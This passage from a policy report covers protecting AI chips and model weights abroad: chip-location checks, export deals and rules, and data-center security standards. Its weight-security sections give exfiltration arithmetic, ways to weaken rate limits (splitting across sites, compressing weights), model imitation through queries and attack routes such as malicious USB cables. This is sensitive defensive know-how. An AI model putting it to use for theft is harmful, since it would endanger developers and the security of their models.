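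The law may not lead to pings at all. The House committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose the method. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a year is too long and that "periodic" doesn't mean random. The second objection is sound, because a buyer who can predict an audit has time to borrow servers to stand in for missing ones.

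### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is better evidence than Foster's recollection. It shows that the company thinks it can run such a system, but not that the system will catch determined smugglers.

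Foreign buyers worry that a chip that reports its location could also spy on them or shut down on command. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and disabled remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch or a built-in tracker.

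CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text "explicitly forbids" these features. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that restricts where a chip works. A company could still add one. Buyers also have some reason to expect pressure to do so, since IAPS suggests that regulators could eventually use location data to slow or disable chips in forbidden places.

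Whether location checks expose customers to spying depends on the design. A ping needs to carry only a random number and a signature, which reveal almost nothing about a customer's work. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on usage, temperature and power, and sends it to an American company. A buyer that objects to this might accept a system that handles only pings. CSET recommends that an independent, certified organization run the servers. The system would then also not depend on a chip maker to report its own customers.

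These worries could cost American companies sales. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. There are fewer sales left to lose in China, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Elsewhere, location checks might even help sales. IAPS argues that governments would have less need for restrictions on whole countries if exporters could show where their chips were. That argument became stronger in November 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule required licenses for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and several other countries.

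A more basic objection is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Neither pings nor chip counts can detect this kind of remote use.

Some data centers stay off the internet for security, so their chips can't answer pings from outside. The bill would let these sites use on-site audits instead. Operators with the most valuable model weights may well prefer audits, because every outside connection is another way someone could steal the weights.

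## What does it take to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets?

A thief who copies weights over a network needs time as well as access. The time depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

copying time = size in bits ÷ bits sent per second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
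|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

### Limits on outgoing data

An operator can slow the theft of model weights by fitting the network's exits with hardware that can't send data faster than a chosen rate. The limit holds even if the thief has taken over every computer behind that hardware, and nobody has to recognize the stolen data as it leaves. RAND includes such hardware among its measures for SL4.

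A slow connection is fast enough for text. A token takes up about four bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for around 600 people to receive answers at once at 50 tokens per second each. But a public service that sends out a million tokens per second needs about 32 megabits per second, and a connection that fast could carry out a terabyte of stolen data in about three days. Limits on outgoing data therefore suit a research team or a government office much better than a company with millions of customers.

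The limit delays thieves less if the same model runs at several sites. With ten sites and a 1-megabit-per-second connection at each, thieves inside all ten could copy a different tenth of the model from each and finish in about nine days. They could also compress the weights first to half a byte per parameter instead of one, which would halve the copying time but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

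A 93-day delay helps only if, in that time, someone notices the theft or the model loses its value. RAND says that most campaigns by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Still, a cautious thief who used only a tenth of a 1-megabit connection would need about two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

None of this stops someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive. A fast solid-state drive can take in a terabyte in under ten minutes once plugged into a machine that holds the weights in readable form. To prevent that, an operator has to disable the ports, encrypt the stored weights and keep the keys away from anyone who handles the drives. RAND's measures for SL3 let authorized staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and SL4 adds a ban on bringing devices near the machines. Drives sent out for repair need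 the same care as broken chips, since a failed drive may still hold most of a model.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could gain access to a model's weights, drawing on published cases and interviews with 32 experts. It found evidence that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. RAND doesn't say which ones guards and fences could stop, but readers can judge roughly from what each involves.

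| Group | Routes | Examples | What guards and fences can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, passwords and access systems | 15 | Unpatched flaws, stolen passwords, forgotten copies of the weights | Almost nothing |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, imitating a model from its answers | Almost nothing |
| Isolated networks, stray signals and wiretaps | 3 | Reading data from radio emissions | Keep some listening equipment at a distance |
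| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins, military takeover | Stop or hinder about five |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampered equipment, vendors with access to data | Little |
| People | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | Little, because insiders have badges |

Guards can't fully block even the physical routes, because they can't protect an engineer's laptop at home or hold off an army.

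A site can therefore have an excellent record on chips and still have its weights stolen. Even if inspectors watch every exit, seal the racks and find every chip in place at each recount, a thief may be able to log in from another continent with an administrator's stolen password. Guards against chip theft also concentrate on what people carry out, so they may miss a device brought in to steal weights. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. A technician could carry one through the gate without attracting attention.

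In two of the AI-specific routes, an attacker sends the model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct parts of it or to train an imitation, without copying the file. Limiting outgoing data does little to stop this, because the model has to send answers to its users. RAND's measures for SL3 include limiting how many requests a single account can make.

The experts agreed fairly well about software attacks and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about attacks through physical access, suppliers or spies, and about what the most capable states can do. Opinions varied especially widely on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical traces such as a machine's power use or radio emissions. The estimates are therefore least reliable for sites designed to withstand a leading intelligence agency.

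RAND's general advice for SL3 and above is to reduce what attackers can target by giving fewer people access, keeping less software near the weights, and using two independent layers of security in case one fails. Two designs published in 2026 take this approach much further.

### Isolated enclaves for training and research

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary standard from the task force that Thiergart leads. It covers measures that a developer has to start years in advance, such as constructing buildings and getting security features into chips. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and it wants developers to be able to put SL5 into operation within six months of deciding to.

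The design's outer network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Researchers work on this network, and AI models can run experiments there in confined environments. The outer network contains *weight enclaves*, smaller isolated networks for work that needs the weights, such as training a model, running it or studying its internals. Enclaves run only programs that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can write code there and run it immediately. Results leave through a connection with a hardware speed limit.

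Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit open because it depends on the size of the model. To keep it low, they suggest reducing the data that has to leave the enclave, for example by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer. The approach assumes the weights are far larger than the useful output, and the researchers say developers will need other controls where that isn't true.

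The speed limit is a serious obstacle to training one model across several buildings. The sites have to exchange updates repeatedly, and a full set of updates can be about as large as the model, so a connection fast enough to carry them is also fast enough to leak the weights. The draft therefore confines each enclave to one building and requires larger transfers between enclaves to go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could manage with one exchange a day, but they accept that the rule may make distributed training infeasible. The speed limit gives developers another reason, besides the cost of inspectors, to concentrate chips in fewer places.

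Most of the building rules come from American standards for rooms where intelligence agencies handle classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding. The rules forbid windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Racks that process the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which must reduce the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

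The chips have to change too. In an ordinary server, the main processor can often read the AI chip's memory, so a hacker who controls that processor may be able to read the weights. The draft calls for chips that:

- block the main processor from sensitive memory
- decrypt data only inside the chip
- encrypt what they send to other chips
- run only signed code
- detect physical tampering.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a protected area of the main processor to secure model weights and algorithmic secrets. Commercial security features generally aren't designed to stop someone with physical access. Chip makers have to include these features before they finish a design, so a developer can't order them when the need becomes urgent.

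Even when code is signed, an attacker could run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data. Possible remedies are to have firmware accept only approved sequences, or to combine many steps into one program that engineers check as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either would work for everything a developer needs to do.

The draft sorts staff into five levels of access. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. They fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for American security clearances, sit for interviews and accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The developer screens them again every 13 months.

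Thiergart and colleagues give no building costs. Their design uses an isolated network, which can't serve the public. A developer that sells access to its best model would need to keep another copy elsewhere, which a thief could target instead. They mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model might be worth more used internally than sold to customers.

### A data center that only runs finished models

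RAND's secure inference data center is only for inference, which means running trained models. Because nobody trains or modifies models there, it can operate without much of the equipment and software, and many of the people, that a research site needs.

RAND divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, which are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. For example, one end of a fiber may have a light source and the other only a sensor. A site could take in questions through one diode and send out answers through another. An attacker who got malicious code in through the first couldn't get data out through that link. But the outgoing diode could still carry stolen data, so it would also need a speed limit and some check on what it sends.

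RAND also calls for formal verification of critical components, including the protocols that pass data between the separated parts. Engineers write down exactly what a component should do, then prove mathematically that its design does this. Such proofs are practical for a small circuit or program but extremely difficult for all the software on an ordinary server, which is one reason to include only the few features needed for a single purpose. A proof also depends on its assumptions, so if the engineers never considered radio emissions, for example, even a flawless proof may not cover them.

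The site's users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make the site unsuitable for many other uses. Comer and Young (2026) reached similar conclusions in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* about how to protect an AI data center from a state. They chose custom equipment, no networking, very few people on site and a service that tolerates delays. In their view, adding controls to a general-purpose data center can improve its security only to a limited extent.

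Keeping a site's software unchanged makes attacks harder, but it also delays better models and fixes for newly discovered flaws. An emergency service may accept that delay, but most businesses wouldn't.

RAND considers the technologies proven but advises interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody has yet shown the technologies working together. Public estimates of the cost and construction time are hard to find.

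### Rival tenants in one building

Either design would be hard to achieve in a building with other tenants. In colocation, several companies rent racks in the same data center and depend on the same power supply, cooling plant and network links. According to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), more than nine in ten of the world's public data centers work this way, and colocation provides about a fifth of all computing capacity.

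Neither figure is easy to trace to an original source, so both are best treated as rough. The first is also high almost by definition if "public" means open to paying tenants. The second is more informative and implies that most of the world's computing capacity is outside such buildings.

Shah and Feldman worry that an American developer could have its servers inches from the servers of a Chinese company that is bound by China's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors often service the machines. A contractor or tenant with regular access could plant a listening device near another company's rack, or replace a part with one altered to send data elsewhere. Flaws in shared software, or in the systems that manage and cool the building, sometimes let one tenant see into another's systems or disrupt them.

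They think the danger is greatest overseas. American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space in Southeast Asia, and landlords rarely publicize who their other tenants are. However, they describe no case in which a neighboring tenant stole model weights. The largest training clusters tend to fill whole buildings, so the risk probably falls mainly on smaller installations that run finished models. Those installations still matter because each needs a complete copy of the weights.

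A developer can reduce the risk by finding out who the other tenants are before signing a lease, having its own staff maintain its racks, and inspecting every replacement part. The host country can help by requiring landlords to disclose their tenants and screen their contractors. It is less clear how much separation a weight enclave needs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether it needs its own rack, room or building, and how far it can share power, cooling and fire protection with its neighbors.

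### Where existing standards fall short

Operators often reassure customers with certificates showing they meet a recognized security standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares several of the most common standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models for a single owner. It finds the standards effective in the settings they were written for, but says none was written for AI training.

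Ordinary security tools mainly inspect traffic entering and leaving a data center. But in a training cluster, enormous amounts of data move between the chips, often too fast for those tools to examine.

Training also creates more copies of the weights to protect. The system regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let training resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable set of weights, and the last one may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Yet existing standards don't adequately cover the systems that store checkpoints.

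The Foundation for American Innovation also warns about the small controllers that let administrators restart or reconfigure servers remotely. An attacker who reaches the network linking these controllers may be able to spread across the cluster. Few commercial standards adequately cover radio emissions. The foundation recommends that developers start from an established catalog of controls and add requirements for AI, as Thiergart and colleagues did in their draft.

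Official standards are beginning to appear. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which took comments on it until September 25, 2026. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the fence, the building, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. An operator would most need the host country's help in the areas it leaves out.

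The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for the platforms that run AI in data centers, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. So IAPS's complaint that AI data centers have no standard of their own is becoming less true. But no finished official standard seems to cover an AI data center's computers, building, suppliers and staff together yet.

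### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Because algorithmic secrets are spread across code, messages and people's memories, a developer can't confine them to a few servers as it can weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain algorithmic secrets. The people they consulted rated human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may accidentally give away a valuable technique in a conference talk or over dinner.

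Limits on the rate of outgoing data do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets, because the files are so small. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 48 seconds to send two thousand pages of plain text (about 6 megabytes), compared with about three months for the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their five levels of protection for secrets insight security levels, or ISL1 to ISL5. The first two are mostly good practices that many frontier developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, a program to detect disloyal insiders, segmented networks and checks on suppliers. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might work in isolated, shielded facilities, undergo vetting to government standards and accept limits on their travel and communication. All of these measures are in addition to suitable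 protection for the weights, because someone who obtains the weights can infer some of the methods from them.

The main principle from ISL2 upward is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the part of a secret they need. A researcher who improves the training data might not learn the design of the model, so bribing that person would give a rival less. Compartmentalization also slows research, because people can't combine ideas they aren't allowed to hear, and an engineer may spend weeks on a problem another team has already solved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for secrets than for weights, since the restrictions affect so much of the working day.

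The best-documented theft of this kind happened at Google. According to the US Justice Department, Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the hardware and software that let thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors said he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he was involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded.

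Google discovered the uploads in late 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison.

Ding had legitimate access to the material, so he didn't need to break in or exploit a software flaw, and guards at Google's data centers would have had no reason to stop him. A conviction may deter other employees, but it can't take back knowledge that people have already gained from reading the material.

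### How secure are developers and operators now?

There is very little public evidence of weight theft. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025, and it is hard to find one since.

However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within days someone posted the weights online. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, so these leaks are little evidence of how well its own servers would have withstood an attack.

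The lack of confirmed thefts isn't very reassuring. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a developer that does discover one has reasons to keep quiet. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The available evidence suggests that current defenses would struggle against a capable state. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines. Even SL2, RAND's security level for stopping only opportunistic professional hackers, requires keeping weights exclusively on servers. IAPS judged that AI data centers weren't on track to withstand the most advanced state attackers.

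Developers have made some progress. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights, though its stated aim at the time was to stop most non-state attackers. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't mean that their companies endorse or meet it. Judging by the task force's target of 2028 or 2029, SL5 is still some way off for companies that train frontier models. Outsiders can't easily check how close any of them is, because publishing a full account of a company's defenses would help attackers.

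### What only a government can add

Thiergart and colleagues describe their staff rules as the strongest feasible private substitute for a security clearance. A company can call an applicant's references and check public records, but it can't search intelligence files, so it may not be able to learn that a foreign intelligence service has approached the applicant. Privacy laws in some places, including California and Illinois, may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need classified government contracts, an arrangement for sharing information or new laws.

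Governments can also warn companies about attacks in progress. An intelligence agency may know which developer a rival state is targeting, or which supplier it has infiltrated, long before the victim notices. The warning is useful only if someone at the company has clearance to receive it and enough authority to act on it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, lists intelligence sharing as one way a government could take part. IAPS suggests either a voluntary sharing arrangement or bringing AI data centers under planned American rules for reporting cyber incidents. Reporting would also give the government information from companies, which would help because one company's breach may reveal how attackers intend to enter the next.

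Some equipment is also available only through governments. The US National Security Agency certifies encryption devices to a higher standard than the SL5 draft's, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. A government could also inspect and approve buildings. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its site, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that provides. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national program to work on hardware, software, staff and facilities together.

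When a data center is abroad, two governments may have to divide these tasks. At Sines, for example, Portuguese authorities are better placed to check a local technician's background, while American agencies may know more about who is trying to recruit people with access to American models. Microsoft and Start Campus can't compel either government to share what it knows.

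## What have governments and operators agreed to do, and what can each contribute?

Since 2024, governments and companies have made several agreements about American AI chips in foreign data centers. Most of the published terms cover who may buy or rent the chips, and few cover how to guard a site. The parties have kept most of the detailed security terms secret.

### Who can do what

| Party | What it controls | Why the others can't do it instead |
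|---|---|---|
| Operator | Access, inventory, staff and networks | Officials see the site only on visits, so they can't spot a missing server the same day or cut a suspicious connection within minutes |
| Host country | Police and military protection, background checks, customs searches, intelligence warnings, criminal penalties | An operator can fire a thief but can't arrest one, and foreign officials have no authority to stop a truck |
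| Exporting country | Conditions on sales and the supply of further chips | An operator has no reason to cut off its own supply, and a host country usually wants the investment |

Suppose a technician smuggles ten servers out of a data center in a van over a weekend. The operator notices they are missing and sends the serial numbers to the police. The police look for the van, and customs officers check outgoing air freight. The exporting country can alert other governments and ask the chip maker to watch for those serial numbers in repair requests. None of this can start until the operator reports the loss, so any agreement should set a reporting deadline in hours and name the office that receives the report.

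Nobody is clearly responsible for the shipment between the airport and the data center. The supplier may consider the sale complete, the operator may not yet expect the truck, and the police have no reason to look for it. Ordinary thieves have their best chance on this journey, so the parties need to decide in advance who is responsible for each leg.

The exporting country has the most leverage before it approves a shipment. Installed chips keep working after a dispute, so threatening to withhold future shipments only works on an operator that wants the next generation of chips. Most large cloud companies do, but the threat won't deter a front company that plans to divert one big order and then close.

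### Microsoft's contract with G42

In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese companies, so Microsoft and G42 consulted the US and UAE governments and signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

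Microsoft and G42 have never published the text of their agreement. According to their public statements and news reports at the time, G42 promised to follow American trade and security rules, check who its customers were, and keep Chinese companies from using Microsoft's technology to train models. It also reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

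Despite the agreement's name, a company does much of the checking. Microsoft knows its own technology and can monitor the partnership from the inside every day, which few governments could do. But it also owns part of G42, so reporting a serious breach would damage its own investment. Financial damages are also a poor remedy for stolen weights. The US government can impose a separate and probably stronger penalty by refusing export licenses. By late 2025 it had licensed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to more than 80,000 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE.

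Smith also said that a later phase might bring model weights to the UAE. Microsoft was considering encrypting them or keeping them in a separately locked area of the data center. Either would be a sensible start, but outsiders can't tell from a general description whether it would stop a state from stealing the weights.

### The US program for trusted data centers

The Data Center Validated End User program, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created in October 2024, came closest of any arrangement to three-way cooperation. It allowed an approved operator to receive AI chips at named sites without a new license for every shipment. The rule gave each of the three parties a role (Federal Register, 2024).

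The operator had to describe its guards, access rules, network, staff screening and suppliers. It also had to list current and potential customers, unless the law prohibited it, and explain how much computing each use would need. Its cybersecurity plan had to meet relevant American standards. It couldn't pass the chips to anyone else, even within the same country, and could move them only between its own approved sites.

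The American reviewers would consider the host country's export controls and whether it had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. An operator therefore couldn't complete a strong application without the host government's help, though the rule didn't specify what the assurances had to contain.

BIS could inspect sites and records, and could suspend or revoke an approval. The operator had to report twice a year on its chip inventory, who had received the chips and when, and how it and its customers were using them.

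These reports would be even slower to reveal a theft than the draft treaty's 90-day register updates. The report covering January to June was due on July 15, so a theft of chips on January 1 might not show up in a report for 195 days. Operators also had to report material changes promptly, which would presumably include a large theft, but this relied on them noticing the theft and admitting it.

The program's one useful rule about deliveries required the supplier to send the operator a written list of each shipment's contents. But the two companies could agree on when the list was sent, and it could be after the shipment had left. A better rule would require the list before departure, so that the operator would know if a shipment was late.

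In January 2025 the Biden administration split the program in two as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the change reflected the possibility that different parties might own a data center, guard it, own its chips and control access to them. One version would have let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centers in most of the world under a single approval, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and those countries. The other covered specified sites and capped their size.

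The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS repealed the rule in November 2026 and removed the Data Center Validated End User program, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The older validated-user program for other goods remains. BIS had expected about ten applications for the data center program, but there seems to be no public record of any site being approved, so nobody can say how well it would have worked.

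The older program shows that an approved company can lose its status without doing anything wrong. In 2025 BIS withdrew approval from foreign-owned chip plants in China and gave them 120 days to obtain licenses. In its announcement, *Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs in China*, BIS justified this partly by saying that no American-owned plant had the same privilege. An operator deciding whether to pay for expensive security would have to consider that a later administration might cancel the reward.

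### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025 the United States reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. Saudi Arabia made its own arrangements for Humain, a state-backed company, to build large data centers.

The Commerce Department approved the first big purchases in November 2025. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements. BIS would oversee compliance. The department didn't publish the requirements, so outsiders don't know how often the companies must report, whether inspectors can count chips without warning, or which failures would make the companies lose their licenses.

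At the B300 speed used earlier, 35,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. If a company lost track of 1 percent of them, the missing 350 could do it in about 37 days.

Both countries also agreed to invest in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says the licenses reportedly required a dollar of American AI investment for every dollar spent at home. These investments may give a host country more to lose if it breaks a promise, because the United States could freeze or restrict assets on its own soil. But they don't directly protect chips or model weights, and a president who wants the investment to continue may also be slower to punish a violation.

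In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE, but not Saudi Arabia, into a group of countries that get easier access to controlled goods. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the multilateral regimes through which countries coordinate export controls.

The UAE's government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can now receive AI chips without a license. G42 and its cloud company Core42 can too, but their approval lasts only 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list of approved recipients. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that the final recipient and every end user must be on the list, but the purchaser and any intermediaries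 don't have to be. A chip can therefore pass through companies that BIS hasn't approved before it reaches an approved one.

License-free access may also weaken supervision. A license can carry conditions on guards, customers and reports, and BIS can refuse the next license. Without licenses, those duties have to come from the approval or from the unpublished agreement between the governments. Other Emirati companies can apply to join the list, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process undefined. BIS will judge each applicant partly by its compliance record and has 30 days to decide, which leaves little time to test a security plan.

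A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change would end debate within the administration over licenses for companies such as G42. That would remove a check on shipments to a company that some officials feared might serve Chinese customers, though supporters may see it as removing a delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule, citing reported concerns about diversion to China and saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump crypto company. If she is right about the purchase, rivals and allies have some reason to doubt that Washington would cut G42 off.

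### The draft rule of March 2026

In early March 2026, Reuters described a draft US rule that would have made security duties depend on the size of an installation (*US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, Reuters via The Indian Express).

| Size of installation | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possible exemption from a license if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented linking them to others |
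| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the foreign firm's government to the US government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by American export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

Tom's Hardware described the steps slightly differently, reporting faster approval for up to 1,000 GB300s and on-site inspections for medium-sized installations. The accounts may reflect different readings of a document that was still changing.

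Tying duties to size makes sense because a full-time inspection team costs about the same at a small site as at a large one. But the lowest step was lenient compared with the draft treaty. A thousand GB300s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 days. They would also cost nearly $70 million at the American server price, enough to attract thieves. The software condition would help by keeping the chips from working together, provided the owner couldn't remove it. A state or a well-funded smuggler with physical control of the servers would have a good chance of removing it.

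Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help stop diversion and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. He also thought it was too broad, because it applied to allies too, and worried that the government would use it as leverage in negotiations. Seeking leverage can conflict with improving security, because a country that can get chips by investing more money has less reason to spend on inspections.

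The Commerce Department withdrew its draft rule on AI chip exports on March 13, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies. An official quoted in CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* called all earlier discussions preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreements within the administration. Eastland's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (2026) noted that the government's website gave no reason.

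### The rule that replaced it

The rule BIS issued in November 2026 focuses instead on who uses the chips, and it closes part of the gap left by counting them. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026).

A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies with parent companies there. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

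Operators have to check who owns and controls their customers. If an operator can't or won't share the results, the law presumes that the supplier knows about the forbidden use, which gives suppliers a strong reason to ask questions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also binds operators that had no part in importing the chips, and makes no exception for American-run data centers.

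A Chinese company could rent 10²⁴ FLOP of computing from one operator and stay within the rule's threshold. At the slower speed used earlier, 750 H100s would perform that much in about 39 days. The rule adds up the computing at linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a contract among them. But a customer seems able to avoid it by renting from several unconnected operators.

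Data centers that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future chips. BIS may have trouble defending this part in court. It used to advise companies that providing computing power wasn't an export, and it supported a bill that would have given it clearer authority over remote access. WilmerHale notes that Congress hasn't passed the bill.

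The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Reviewers will consider how well each country controls exports and cooperates with American investigators. Buyers with American headquarters don't need a license, but their suppliers must report the product, quantity, destination and users every month. These reports are much better than the old program's twice-yearly ones, but they cover shipments and don't confirm that the chips are still in their racks.

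BIS still has to check what companies tell it. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that a single American export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. One officer could visit a few suspicious sites but couldn't regularly count chips across the region. The Chip Security Act's location checks might help BIS choose which sites to visit.

### Host countries with their own rules

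Regardless of what American law requires, some governments protect data centers because hospitals, banks and public services depend on them. Britain classified data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and made a government team responsible for monitoring threats and coordinating the emergency services after an attack. British security agencies also publish voluntary guidance for data center owners on securing the perimeter, server halls, staff and suppliers.

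A British bill introduced in November 2025 would add legal duties. As introduced, it covers commercial data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or roughly 800 H100s by Nvidia's power rating. For data centers that companies run for their own use, the threshold is 10 megawatts, or roughly 8,000 H100s. Operators would have to send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours. Regulators could fine the worst offenders £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

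The European Union's NIS2 directive sets similar reporting deadlines and applies to companies that sell data center services, so Portugal has to apply it to sites like Sines. The directive doesn't count a company's in-house data center as a data center service. A developer that trains models only in its own building might therefore not be covered by this part of the directive.

These laws are a good basis for cooperation because they already require operators to report incidents to a regulator by a deadline or face a fine. But lawmakers wrote them mainly to keep services running, and a thief can copy a tenant's weights or take unplugged spare chips without causing an outage. A host country could fill this gap fairly easily by adding stolen AI chips and suspected weight theft to the list of incidents that operators must report.

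Malaysia is moving in this direction, though mostly under American pressure. Since July 2025 it has required permits to export or transship American AI chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centers would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysian officials could compare these figures. This would reveal a half-empty building but not the loss of a few racks, as the example of the 12,500 servers showed.

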